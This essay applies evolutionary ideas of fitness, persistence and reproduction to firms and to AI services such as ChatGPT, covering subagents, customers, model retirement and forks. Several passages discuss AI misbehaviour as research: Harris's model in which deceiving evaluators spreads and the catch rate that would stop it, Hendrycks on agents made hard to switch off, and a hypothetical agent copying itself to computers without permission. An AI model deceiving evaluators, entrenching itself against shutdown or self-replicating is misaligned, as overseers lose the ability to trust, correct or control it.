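Dollimore answered before their article appeared in print. In a second reply (2013), also titled *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology*, she accuses them of demanding a close biological analogy when only the general principles of variation, inheritance and selection need to hold. She points out that biologists also struggle to draw the boundaries of species but still study evolution.

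Reydon and Scholz have the stronger argument about firms in general, since most firms have no offspring. But Dollimore is right that selection can still act on routines. An industry can become more efficient as good routines spread, even if its firms do not form a Darwinian population. Anyone scoring a firm should therefore say whether the score applies to the firm or its routines.

### Spin-offs and franchises

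Dollimore's best evidence comes from firms that do reproduce. In a *spin-off*, a company turns one of its divisions into a new firm, or a group of employees leaves to start one. She cites research on the hard disk drive industry, which found that the know-how founders brought from the parent firm affected whether they formed a new firm and how well it survived. Other studies found that people who start firms in an industry where they have worked do better than outsiders.

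A spin-off started by departing employees meets both tests used earlier for aspen seedlings and ant buds. It begins again from a founding stage, and it can change its routines without a parent company's permission. It should count as reproduction even if it has no single parent because its founders came from several companies. A division that the parent company still owns and directs is closer to an ant bud that still exchanges workers with its parent colony.

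Franchises are harder to classify. A *franchise* is a business that pays to use another company's brand and methods, as many McDonald's and Subway restaurants do. Dollimore counts franchises as offspring because they copy the parent closely, and cites research finding that exact copying helped franchise networks grow. But an outlet that must follow the formula cannot vary much on its own. It has its own owner and can go bankrupt alone, yet a scandal about the brand could damage every outlet. By the same tests, a new outlet is growth of the network, and we should record each owner's survival separately. If an owner leaves the network and adapts the formula, there is a much stronger case for counting the new business as offspring.

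Dollimore also describes mergers as a form of "mating" that mixes routines. Mergers do mix routines, but they turn two firms into one, whereas parents normally survive mating and add to the number of individuals. A merger is therefore a fusion of firms, though it may help their routines spread.

These cases are common in some industries, but most firms do not reproduce. The biologist Paul Rainey has discussed businesses that copy themselves through AI. Such copying would make reproduction a more useful measure of fitness.

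### Growth without a better routine

A firm may grow because it has more money than its rivals. Suppose investors fund G to sell below cost, at the price it could charge if its efficiency were 1.3. Customers respond to the price, so the average in the equation rises to 1.26 and G gains 1.2 percentage points of the market in a year instead of losing 2.4. G is no more efficient than before, so it will start losing share again when the money runs out. Capital may also help a firm survive. Daepp and colleagues found that companies which were larger when they entered the database tended to last longer, and that fewer companies than expected died in their first years there, perhaps because they had just raised money by selling shares.

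Luck can also produce very large differences. If 1,000 identical firms have yearly growth that varies at random with the same standard deviation of 30 percentage points, then after ten years the ten largest will typically be at least nine times the size of the median firm. Someone who studied only those ten could find many admirable routines, but the other 990 firms would have the same ones.

The trait that helps a firm grow may not be efficiency. *Scalable versus Productive Technologies* finds that productivity rises with revenue up to about the 90th percentile of firms, then falls sharply among the largest. *Returns to scale*, or how much output rises when a firm increases all its inputs together, keep rising with revenue even among the largest firms. The largest firms are therefore especially good at expanding but not especially efficient. Their ability to expand may be a real advantage,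 but a large market share is poor evidence of efficiency.

To claim that a firm has grown because of a heritable advantage, we would need to identify the routine responsible and check whether it also benefits other plants and firms that use it. The case is strong if plants that adopt the routine improve more than similar plants that do not, and if spin-offs whose founders know it do better than other new firms. If the benefits disappear without the parent firm's money and brand, they probably came from those rather than from the routine.

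## Scoring an AI system that adds subagents and customers

An *AI system* here means a service that lasts through changes of model, together with the models and subagents running in it. A *subagent* is an AI process that another AI process starts and directs to do part of a task. Like most firms, an AI system can grow for years without founding another of its kind. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is a good test case because OpenAI regularly announces how many people use it and often changes the models behind it.

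### Model, product or company

ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), and was still running four years later. OpenAI planned to keep GPT-5.5, one of the models behind it, in ChatGPT for only 174 days. El Balad's *وداعًا GPT-5.5.. أوبن إيه آي تحدد موعد إيقاف النموذج وتطالب المستخدمين بالانتقال* (2026) dates the model's release to 23 April 2026 and its planned withdrawal to 14 October. That report and BusinessToday's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* both came out before the withdrawal, so the actual period may have differed.

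OpenAI also planned to keep GPT-5.5 in its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call a model. The model would therefore disappear from one place and survive in another, as a plant species can.

| Unit | Began | Expected state in December 2026 | Persistence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT | April 2026 | Withdrawn in October | 174 days, as planned |
| GPT-5.5 in the API | April 2026 | Still available | About 7 months |
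| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Running | 4 years |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | Operating | 11 years |

Measured growth also depends on whether the unit is the model or the product. El Balad reports that ChatGPT conversations would move automatically to whichever model OpenAI made the new default. On the day of the change, a score for each model would show GPT-5.5 losing all its ChatGPT users and the new default gaining them, even though ChatGPT itself would lose hardly any users and most customers would notice very little.

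The product, ChatGPT, fits the definition of an AI system best. The company is a poor substitute because OpenAI could close ChatGPT and survive by selling access to its models, or sell ChatGPT to another firm and then fail. As with a reef, an observer should decide in advance what counts as ChatGPT's end. One reasonable rule is that it ends when customers can no longer use their accounts and past conversations with the service or any successor. By this rule, ChatGPT would survive a new model, name or owner.

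### Subagents and stems

Subagents resemble the ramets of a clonal plant in that both are repeated parts started by existing ones. Under the rule that counts an aspen sucker as growth, a new subagent is growth at most. It does not start a new service, and if it runs on the same model as the agent that started it, it has little variation of its own to pass on.

Aspen stems last longer than most subagents. They live so long that a clone with more of them this year will probably have more next year too. Most subagents end with their task, so their number rises and falls with the workload, much as a tree's leaves come and go with the seasons. A drop in the number of subagents doesn't by itself mean that the system has shrunk.

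The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds at a time without human intervention. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous October. These figures suggest that most pieces of work are short, but they don't measure the lifetimes of subagents, since an agent can work through many stretches and start several subagents in one of them.

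Anthropic also reported that in August 2026, about 30,000 of its agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its main internal platform, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The count doesn't show how many were subagents that other agents started, and it leaves out agents that Anthropic's customers run.

A count of agents running at once also says little about how many start and finish. When the number is steady,

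number running = number started per day × average duration in days.

To keep 30,000 agents running, Anthropic would have to start about 58 million a day if the average agent lasted 45 seconds, 960,000 if it lasted 45 minutes, and 30,000 if it lasted a full day. Counting each start as a birth could therefore give birth rates that differ almost 2,000-fold for the same number of running agents.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If they all came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds. An agent that lasted 45 seconds would often finish before making a decision, so the average agent on this platform probably ran for much longer.

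A better growth score would measure how many agents the service can run at once. Suppose a large project ends and the number running drops from 30,000 to 20,000 overnight. If the company still has the computers and can pay for them, it can have 30,000 running again the next morning, so only the workload has shrunk. If the company had given up a third of its computers, the service would have lost capacity that takes time to replace.

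Some agents do last beyond a single task. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced *dots*, personal agents that run continuously and act without a prompt. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) says that a dot watches its user's email and calendar for changes, and gets its own cloud computer for tasks on the web. A dot is closer to a ramet than a short-lived subagent is, because it persists after a task ends. But it could not survive if OpenAI shut down the service, whereas a rooted sucker can live on alone when its neighbours die.

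The number of dots should depend more on the number of subscribers than on the workload. It could also jump because of a change in settings. OpenAI has turned dots on by default for its Enterprise customers, so a count would need to separate used dots from unused ones.

### What customers are to the collective

Customers are harder to classify. They might be parts of the collective, the territory it occupies or its food supply, and a new customer means something different in each case.

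| Customers as | What a new customer adds | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | A new part, so the collective grows | Number of customers |
| Territory | Wider reach, though the collective may be no bigger | Share of possible customers reached |
| Food supply | Resources, if the customer brings in more than they cost | Revenue minus the cost of service |

The case for calling customers parts of the system is strongest where they and the service depend on each other. Some customers have built the service into their own work. El Balad lists what Codex users would have to update before GPT-5.5 disappeared, including custom agents, scheduled tasks and scripts that call the model by name. But the dependence runs mostly one way, because losing any one customer would hardly affect ChatGPT. Customers would also survive if ChatGPT closed, and one person can use both ChatGPT and Claude on the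 same day, whereas a coral polyp cannot belong to two colonies at once.

This overlap makes more sense if we treat customers as territory, since the ranges of two species can overlap too. Territory is also limited, and a service's growth must likewise slow as it runs out of new people to reach.

If customers are a food supply, their number matters less than what they provide. Mediasat reports that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom over 100 million, or about 8 per cent, pay. Free users may bring in some money from advertising, and some will pay later, but each one uses computing power, so a service can add millions of them and end up with less money. Grove P, which needed nearly all the energy it captured, had the same weakness.

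Whether customers count as parts, territory or food can change which company ranks higher. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it disclosed about 40 million customers, while OpenAI had 100 million paying ones. But Mediasat puts Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter at $17 billion, or about $425 per customer, and OpenAI's at $10 billion, or about $100 per paying customer. OpenAI is therefore ahead if customers count as parts or territory, and Anthropic is ahead if they count as food.

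These comparisons are rough because the two companies may define a customer differently, and the revenue figures cover each company as a whole, including API sales. Revenue, like food intake, also leaves out costs, which could reverse the ranking again.

Most of ChatGPT's customers are best described as its food supply. They can leave freely, they would survive the end of the service, and their payments help keep it running. New customers therefore count as growth of the collective only when they bring in resources that it keeps or turns into something lasting, such as computers or staff. The number of users is still worth reporting as a measure of reach.

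### How fast ChatGPT has grown

IT之家's list of the weekly user numbers that OpenAI has announced starts at 100 million in November 2023 and reaches 500 million at the end of March 2025. ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) reported 1.2 billion on 29 September 2026. The number grew 2.4-fold in those last 18 months or so, so the yearly factor is 2.4 to the power of 2/3, or about 1.8.

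The answer depends on the period we choose:

| Period | Weekly users (millions) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to September 2026 | 100 to 1,200 | 2.4 |
| March 2025 to September 2026 | 500 to 1,200 | 1.8 |
| March 2025 to December 2026 | 500 to over 1,200 | at least 1.7 |
| February to September 2026 | over 900 to 1,200 | about 1.6 |
| End of August to end of September 2026 | over 1,000 to 1,200 | up to 8.9 |

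The last row is mostly an effect of rounding. The yearly factor would be about 3 if the true figures were 1.05 and 1.15 billion, and nearly 15 if they were 1 and 1.25 billion. Over 18 months, the same errors in the later figure would keep the result between about 1.7 and 1.8.

OpenAI has also been imprecise about when the rise happened. In *OpenAI*, Kantrowitz quotes Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, as saying in early November that ChatGPT had gone from 1 billion to 1.2 billion "in just the last two months". That would put the growth in September and October. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI announced the first billion in August and had already cited 1.2 billion by late September. If both figures were accurate when OpenAI gave them, there was little growth in October.

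The newest figure, from a press briefing on 2 December, is again "more than 1.2 billion", which could mean anything from just over 1.2 billion to nearly 1.3 billion. Growth since September could therefore have been close to zero, or fast enough to add about 60 per cent in a year. The rate of 1.8 describes the 18 months well enough, but it may no longer have held in December.

ChatGPT's weekly users could not keep growing 1.8-fold a year for long, because they would outnumber the world's population by about the beginning of 2030.

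The number of paying customers has recently grown faster than the number of weekly users. IT之家 reports over 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million business users for February 2026, or about 59 million in total. By December the total was over 100 million, which is a yearly growth factor of about 2. Weekly users grew by a factor of only about 1.5 a year over the same nine months. Comparing the 100 million with the 50 million consumer subscribers alone would wrongly give a yearly factor of 2.5.

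All these rates are net, so a yearly factor of 1.8 could mean that ChatGPT kept 95 of every 100 users and gained 85 new ones, or that it kept 50 and gained 130. Total users would grow at the same rate in both cases until the supply of new users ran out. Two years later, the service would have 90 per cent of its users left in the first case and 25 per cent in the second. Forecasting survival from growth therefore requires knowing the proportion of users who stay each year.

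### What could end an AI product

The hazard of an AI product has at least four sources:

- *Retirement.* The owner withdraws a product or model that still works. OpenAI had already removed the GPT-5.4 models from Codex at the end of August, less than two months before GPT-5.5 was due to leave.
- *Lost funding.* Investors stop paying for a service that costs more than it earns. Fast growth can make this more likely if most new users pay nothing.
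- *Regulation.* A government bans a service or makes it too expensive to run. The effect may be local. In spring 2023, ChatGPT was offline in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority.
- *Replacement.* Customers move to a rival, or the owner merges the product into another one.

These threats affect the units differently. A newer model is the main danger to an old one but usually helps the product, because it gives customers a reason to stay. Lost funding threatens the company and everything it runs.

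For products, the record is too short to give a useful estimate. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares five AI assistants from their launch days: ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. By December 2026 they had run for a combined total of about 18 years and none had shut down, so the hazard is probably below 3/18, or 0.17 a year. At that rate, a product would have an 18 per cent chance of lasting ten years. But a hazard of 0.01 a year would fit the record even better, and would give a 90 per cent chance.

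The estimate also depends on whether renaming a product counts as a death. Google launched Gemini under the name Bard and renamed it in 2024. If we counted the change as the death of Bard, there would be one death in 18 product-years, and the hazard would be about 0.06 a year. That is close to the rate at which companies disappeared from the North American stock market records, but a single renaming is too little evidence to compare the two.

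Waiting for more data will improve the estimate only slowly. Getting the standard error down to a fifth of the estimated hazard takes about 25 deaths. If the true hazard were 0.05 a year, that would require 500 product-years, or 100 years of observing five products.

Other problems would remain even with more data. The five assistants were listed because they became well known, so the list omits any that closed early. The five also share many risks, such as a fall in investment or a new law, that could end several of them at once, so they are much less informative than five independent trials.

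The hazard may also be changing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the non-profit METR found Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. If new models also replace old ones twice as often, each model's hazard doubles.

Politics could raise or lower the hazard. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for government regulation and an industry slowdown, but President Trump rejected the idea of new rules. We can infer little about how products would survive under strict regulation from four years without it in the United States.

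Companies retire models often enough that someone could estimate the models' hazard rate from a longer list, but the estimate would mostly reflect a company's release schedule. OpenAI decides when a model leaves ChatGPT, so its announcement is usually the best forecast of that model's lifespan.

### Performing well and being selected

GPT-5.5 was due to lose all its users in ChatGPT between 13 and 15 October, but its accuracy would not have fallen. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) offers terms for this difference, which it applies to teams, departments and whole firms. *Group fitness* is a group's ability to persist, grow and expand its influence among other groups. *Group performance* is how well the group does its job, including its productivity and the quality of its work.

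For AI, Harré's measures of fitness include how often people use a system, how much computing power it gets and how many new users adopt it. The measures of performance include its accuracy, speed and output per unit of computing power. ChatGPT's growth from 500 million to 1.2 billion weekly users is therefore evidence of fitness, but it doesn't directly measure performance.

A system's growth may not match its capability. An organisation may limit a powerful system because it worries about safety or about depending too much on one tool. A very capable system may also be hard to fit into the way people already work. And a mediocre group can expand because it has institutional advantages, as firm G did when investors paid for its low prices.

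Harré relates fitness to performance with the Price equation, which was also used to track the givers and takers among clonal stems. If each service's performance stays the same, the change in average performance equals the covariance between fitness and performance across services, divided by average fitness.

Suppose three services start the year with equal numbers of users. Service J answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, and its number of users grows 1.2-fold over the year because its owner restricts access. Service K answers 80 per cent correctly and grows 1.6-fold. Service L answers 70 per cent correctly and grows 1.4-fold.

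The covariance is −0.0067 and the average fitness is 1.4, so average performance falls by about half a percentage point. The typical user now gets 79.5 per cent correct answers instead of 80, although none of the services has become worse. If J's owner lifted the restriction and J doubled, the covariance would be positive and the average would rise to about 81.2 per cent.

Researchers cannot tell from the equation which of these cases applies to real AI services. They would have to measure performance and growth separately for many services, then check whether the better ones grew faster when price, funding and access were similar. The sample would need to be large because, with only five well-known assistants, one unusual product could decide the result.

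Some of Harré's fitness measures also depend on which unit is scored. He counts frequent updates as a sign of fitness, which makes sense for a product such as ChatGPT. But for a model, an update may mean that a newer version replaces it. OpenAI's frequent releases would then raise ChatGPT's score while shortening the life of GPT-5.5.

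## Whether persistence and growth describe AI systems better than reproduction

We can describe ChatGPT as one lasting service that changes with each update, which suits a persistence score, or as a line of models that each leave a successor, which suits an offspring count. The more useful description is whichever better predicts the traits AI systems will have in a few years.

### Persistence without descent

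In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) describes a class of AI systems that influence human affairs but do not reproduce. He calls their defining property "persistence without descent" and thinks current large language models broadly fit the description. They take in information from users and other data, and companies retrain and update them. Each new version can keep what earlier versions gained, so improvements can build up in a system that has no offspring.

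Rainey compares this to Lamarckian inheritance and calls the process non-Darwinian. In his account, humans are still the ones who evolve by natural selection, because they reproduce, vary and pass on traits, while the AI system changes the conditions in which they do so. Even if institutions let people have children only in partnership with a particular AI system, the system would have no offspring. Rainey concludes that such systems remain "largely outside the domain of full Darwinian individuality" unless the combination of people and AI reproduces.

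Rainey's reservation is about what kind of individual an AI system is. We can still score the system by persistence, just as we can estimate Pando's hazard even though it has no known offspring. But a long life produces adaptation only if updates keep most of the earlier gains. Suppose each update adds five useful features and breaks 2 per cent of the existing ones. The system will level off at about 250 working features, because 2 per cent of 250 is five. If each update breaks 20 per cent, it will level off at about 25, however long it lasts. Rainey gives no measurements of how much real updates keep.

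### Gradient descent on one network

Arthur makes a more exact claim, that training a single neural network meets his three conditions for cumulative selection. A network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its *parameters*. Training adjusts them to reduce the *loss*, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the required ones. In *gradient descent*, each step follows the rule

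new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the loss.

The gradient points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the parameters towards a lower loss. Arthur argues that the parameters vary randomly because each step uses a random sample of the training data. Good settings last longer than bad ones because the gradient is small near the best setting. A low learning rate stops the network from losing its improvements.

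For example, a network might have one parameter, with a best setting of 3 and a gradient equal to the current setting minus 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter moves by 0.3 in the next step if it is at 0, but by only 0.01 if it is at 2.9. With a learning rate of 2.5, every step overshoots and leaves the parameter 1.5 times as far from 3 as before, so improvements don't accumulate.

However, this network reaches 3 without any randomness. The gradient gives the direction of improvement, whereas the wheels of Arthur's combination lock spin at random. Arthur defines cumulative selection as a random search. He excludes ordinary learning because nobody learns French by making random sounds until a French speaker replies, so he hesitates to call his general process "learning" or "training". The same reasoning counts against his own example, because gradient descent is also a directed search.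 It accumulates improvements, but it is a doubtful case of selection from random variation.

Even if we accept the example, it concerns how long a parameter setting lasts during training, not how long a product lasts in a market. The people who train a network choose the loss function in advance. More training would hardly change the settings of a network with a very low loss, but its owner may still withdraw it, as OpenAI planned to withdraw GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT.

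Training also stops, and a model released with fixed parameters no longer varies. It therefore fails Arthur's first condition, as does his example of a fruit fly with a fixed genome. A service can continue to adapt only if its owner keeps changing it. If a company tried 20 changes a year, kept the five that retained the most customers, and built the next year's changes on those, its service would come close to meeting Arthur's conditions, although engineers would choose most of the changes deliberately. Arthur does not himself extend his theory from networks to services, so this is an inference from it.

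### Copies, forks and businesses

Unlike a grove, software is easy to copy. A developer can duplicate a model's parameters exactly, or *fork* the model by developing a copy separately. Release notes often list a version's ancestors, whereas botanists need genetic data to identify an aspen seedling's parents.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. AI systems differ in their goals and abilities. New ones resemble old ones because developers copy, modify or imitate what came before, and even a model trained from scratch reuses successful designs and data. Some systems also spread more than others. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Google's Chrome attracted users with features such as extensions, while Microsoft's Internet Explorer declined. Microsoft then moved to a new browser, Edge, based on the same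 underlying technology as Chrome, so that technology spread both through Chrome's own growth and through a rival's product.

Hendrycks defines fitness as the degree to which a system propagates, which includes copying, imitation and becoming more prevalent, and he explicitly says that retention does not require reproduction. His argument therefore supports the claim that selection acts on AI systems, but it does not show that we should measure that selection by counting offspring.

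Rainey describes how businesses could begin to reproduce. If a business encoded its routines, knowledge, training methods and decision structures in portable AI, someone could copy that AI to a new site and recruit new staff around it. The new business would resemble its parent in ways that it could pass on. Competition would then favour the businesses that most reliably produced similar descendants, and those businesses would probably select and keep staff who complied with the AI's routines.

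Schönfeldt develops this idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, arguing that most organisations do not replicate today because training people and transferring a structure to them takes a lot of resources. AI agents could carry much of the structure and knowledge, so a new organisation would hire and train people only where it needed them. Schönfeldt describes the results as preliminary. Rainey thanks Schönfeldt for ideas about business structures, so the two papers are not independent support for the idea. Neither paper describes a business that has reproduced in this way.

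Under the test used earlier for spin-offs and franchises, a copied business would count as offspring once it could change its own AI without the parent company's permission. If the parent kept updating every copy centrally, a new copy would count as growth of the parent.

People and AI might also reproduce as a unit. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that children could receive devices whose algorithms come from their parents' devices. In 2025, Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg argued that humans and AI might one day function as a single evolutionary individual. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, explains their comparison with the ancient fusion of two microbes that led to complex cells. One microbe gave rise to the nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion,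 which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, though he accepts that this analysis is speculative.

### Harris's tree of programs

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI reproduction as an endlessly branching tree of possible programs. The tree starts with one program, which may design any of several successors, and these design successors of their own. Harris uses a tree because AI systems may redesign their successors drastically and never return to an earlier design, whereas most DNA mutations are small and roughly reversible. There is plenty of room for new designs, since the number of programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

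A program's *fitness* in this model is the amount of computing that people allot to its descendants. People control that amount, but not which successors the program designs. Each program in the tree has only one parent, so

successor's computing = parent's computing × parent's fitness × chance of designing that successor.

A parent with 10 units of computing and a fitness of 2 passes on 20 units. If it has a 30 per cent chance of designing a particular successor, that successor gets 6 of those units.

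A program's own fitness is a poor predictor of its descendants' success. Suppose program T has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program U and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. If each program starts with one unit of computing, T's lineage has 3 units after one generation and stays at 3. U's lineage grows to 1.5 units, then 2.25, then about 3.4, so it overtakes T's in the third generation.

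Harris measures this long-run success with the *lineage exponent*,

*g* = the limit of *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* grows,

where *Z*(*s*) is the lineage's computing after *s* generations, starting from one unit. It is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation in the long run. T's exponent is 1 and U's is 1.5. An exponent can never be higher for a descendant than for its ancestor, because the ancestor's lineage already includes everything that the descendant will produce.

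Reproduction alone does not guarantee improvement. If each program can design only one successor, and every successor is worse than the last, average fitness falls towards zero. Harris examines two conditions that prevent this:

- *Preservation*: every program has at least some minimum chance of designing a successor that is as fit as itself or fitter. This puts a floor under the lineage's long-run growth, but average fitness can still go up and down forever.
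- *Locking*: every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces further copies. If there is an upper limit to fitness, average fitness then converges on the highest level that the programs can reach.

Suppose a program with a fitness of 2 has a 10 per cent chance of making a locked copy, and all its other descendants have a fitness of 1.

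| Generation | Computing held by locked copies | Computing held by others | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 (the original program) | 2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 102.4 | 1.8 | 1.98 |

Average fitness falls sharply at first because most of the new designs are worse than the original. It recovers because the locked copies keep doubling while the others stay level.

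Locking also makes persistence a special case of reproduction. The calculation is the same whether an old program keeps running or an identical copy replaces it, so we can treat an unchanging service as a line of locked copies, each with one parent and one offspring. The service persists without growing if its fitness is 1 and grows if its fitness is above 1, as a clone does when its λ is above 1. Harris uses locking to prove that fitness converges, so this interpretation is an inference from the mathematics.

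Locking does not describe every lasting service. ChatGPT changes over time, so each major update would count as a new program with its own fitness. Preservation describes this better, provided that updates have a reasonable chance of being at least as successful as the versions they replace.

The model also tracks expected amounts of computing rather than what happens to individual services. The average can therefore be high even when any one service is at serious risk of closing, as with clone D's exposure to disease.

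Harris lists other omissions. Programs in the model do not communicate, form coalitions or adjust their designs in response to each other. They also cannot merge their code or reuse parts of older systems, so no program has two parents. Real developers borrow from several sources, so a strict family tree is a poor record of where a trait came from.

### Breeders and competitors

In Harris's model, people decide which programs receive computing power, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that current AI development is closer to domestication, which they take to mean human control of reproduction, than to evolution in the wild. GPT-5 came about because developers decided what to build, test and release, not because GPT-4 made varied copies of itself that competed.

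They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that those conditions are minimal. Using Godfrey-Smith's scheme, they list several marginal cases of natural selection, including unequal growth without clear births, as among empires and human societies. A service like ChatGPT fits this case well. They add that AI lineages mix because companies share and copy improvements, and that designers make large, planned changes. Both features make AI development less like the standard Darwinian case.

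The main dispute with Hendrycks is about which traits will spread. Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AI, meaning systems that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it. Companies that use the less restricted agent may therefore beat their rivals, who will have to copy them or lose.

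Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks starts from a minimal definition of natural selection but draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. Competition can also reward safety, as it has among airlines, because passengers avoid carriers with bad records. But domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, since armies may choose the most lethal ones, just as some breeders choose vicious dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they "went feral", meaning that they copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources.

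Their reply is persuasive about who does the selecting, but less so about the result. In one version of Harris's model, people control fitness completely, yet deception still spreads. Harris assumes that a program can gain computing resources both through real capability and by deceiving its evaluators, and that these two contributions add together and evolve independently. Given locking and a limit on fitness, both rise to their maximum. If capability can gain a program at most 10 units and deception at most 3, the population moves towards programs that gain all 13.

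Boudry and Friederich doubt that deception could build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. Harris's model includes no such response from evaluators. If evaluators cut off every deceptive program they caught, full deception would be advantageous only if they caught fewer than about 23 per cent of such programs per generation, because 77 per cent of 13 units is about 10. How often evaluators catch deception is therefore a central question, which neither work measures. Harris suggests basing the allotment on objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still find ways to cheat the tests, but deceiving human evaluators would no longer gain them anything.

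Harmful traits could also spread without reproduction. Hendrycks predicts that some agents will become hard to switch off because they have embedded themselves in power grids, financial systems or users' personal lives. Suppose a company runs 100 agents and customers depend heavily on half of them. Each year, the company retires 5 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the others. After five years, customers depend heavily on about 82 per cent of the remaining agents, although no agent has copied itself. Because this process only filters existing agents, it explains why such agents become common but not how they arose.

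### A service, a fork and a self-copying agent

The two measures give different forecasts for different kinds of AI system. For a single service without offspring, a count of offspring is zero and predicts nothing. Persistence and growth predict how many people will use the service, but a trait spreads with the service only if updates keep it. The expected yearly change in a trait's reach is

growth of the service if it survives × chance that the service survives × chance that the trait survives updates.

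If a service grows 1.5-fold a year and has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, its expected number of users rises about 2.5-fold in three years. If one of its traits has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year's updates, the expected number of users that trait reaches rises by only about 26 per cent over the same period. If that chance is 50 per cent, the trait's expected reach falls by more than two thirds while the service grows.

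Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model*. An unaltered copy on another company's computers can survive separately but has no variation of its own, like a strawberry plantlet after the runner has rotted. A fork counts as reproduction once its developers can change it independently and others can build on the result.

Suppose the developer of an open-weight model abandons it after a year, when 20 forks are in use, and the number of forks then grows by 20 per cent a year. Four years later there will be about 41. The original's persistence score is zero, but its traits may survive in all the forks. Counting forks can still mislead, because one fork may have 90 per cent of the users. Harris's measure, the amount of computing that goes to descendants, accounts for this better.

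An agent that copies itself to new computers without permission would be the clearest case for reproduction. A fast agent might make three copies a day and run for an average of half a day, while a slow agent might make one copy every five days and run for an average of ten days.

| Measure | Fast agent | Slow agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average life of one copy | 0.5 days | 10 days |
| Average number of offspring, *W* | 1.5 | 2 |
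| Lineage growth rate, *r*, per day | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Expected copies after 10 days, starting from one | about 22,000 | under 3 |
| Chance that the lineage never dies out | 33% | 50% |

These figures assume that copies live and die independently and never run out of computers. Lifespan and number of offspring both rank the slow agent higher, but the fast agent's traits would probably become far more common, so the rate of reproduction best predicts which traits spread. Bouchard's measure would rank the slow agent higher over a long period because its lineage is more likely to survive. A single security fix could end either lineage if all its copies had the same weakness.

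No published finding establishes how to score subagents or customers in these terms. Treating a new subagent as growth is an inference from aspen suckers, and treating most customers as a food supply is an inference from Van Valen's work on energy. By the same reasoning, a subagent would become offspring if it kept running on computers outside the parent service's control and could change and start its own agents. Opening an account would not make a customer offspring under any of these views, but a customer who forked an open-weight model would have helped the model reproduce.

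### Evidence for each measure

Researchers could compare the measures by recording which AI systems have a trait, and how much people use each system, at two dates. Suppose systems with the trait account for 30 per cent of all use at the first date and 45 per cent two years later. The increase of 15 percentage points might break down like this:

- 8 points because existing services with the trait grew faster or survived more often than services without it.
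- 2 points because forks and other descendants inherited it.
- 5 points because more services added it in updates than dropped it.

Persistence and growth would account for most of the change in this case. If descendants had contributed 8 points and existing services only 2, reproduction would be the better measure. If most of the change had come through updates, neither score would have predicted it well, and researchers would need to study what designers wanted and which rivals they imitated.

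Even without such detailed records, the evidence would favour persistence if the same few services held most of the market for years, their traits survived changes of model, and those traits became rare when a service closed. Reproduction would gain support if traits regularly outlived the systems in which they first appeared, or if lineages with many forks gained users while their founding systems shrank.

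Researchers would also have to check that descendants inherit the trait. If 90 per cent of forks have it when their parent does and 20 per cent have it when their parent does not, ancestry is useful for predicting which forks will have it. If the figures are 70 and 60 per cent, developers are probably taking the trait from many sources, and a family tree will be little help in predicting where it appears next.
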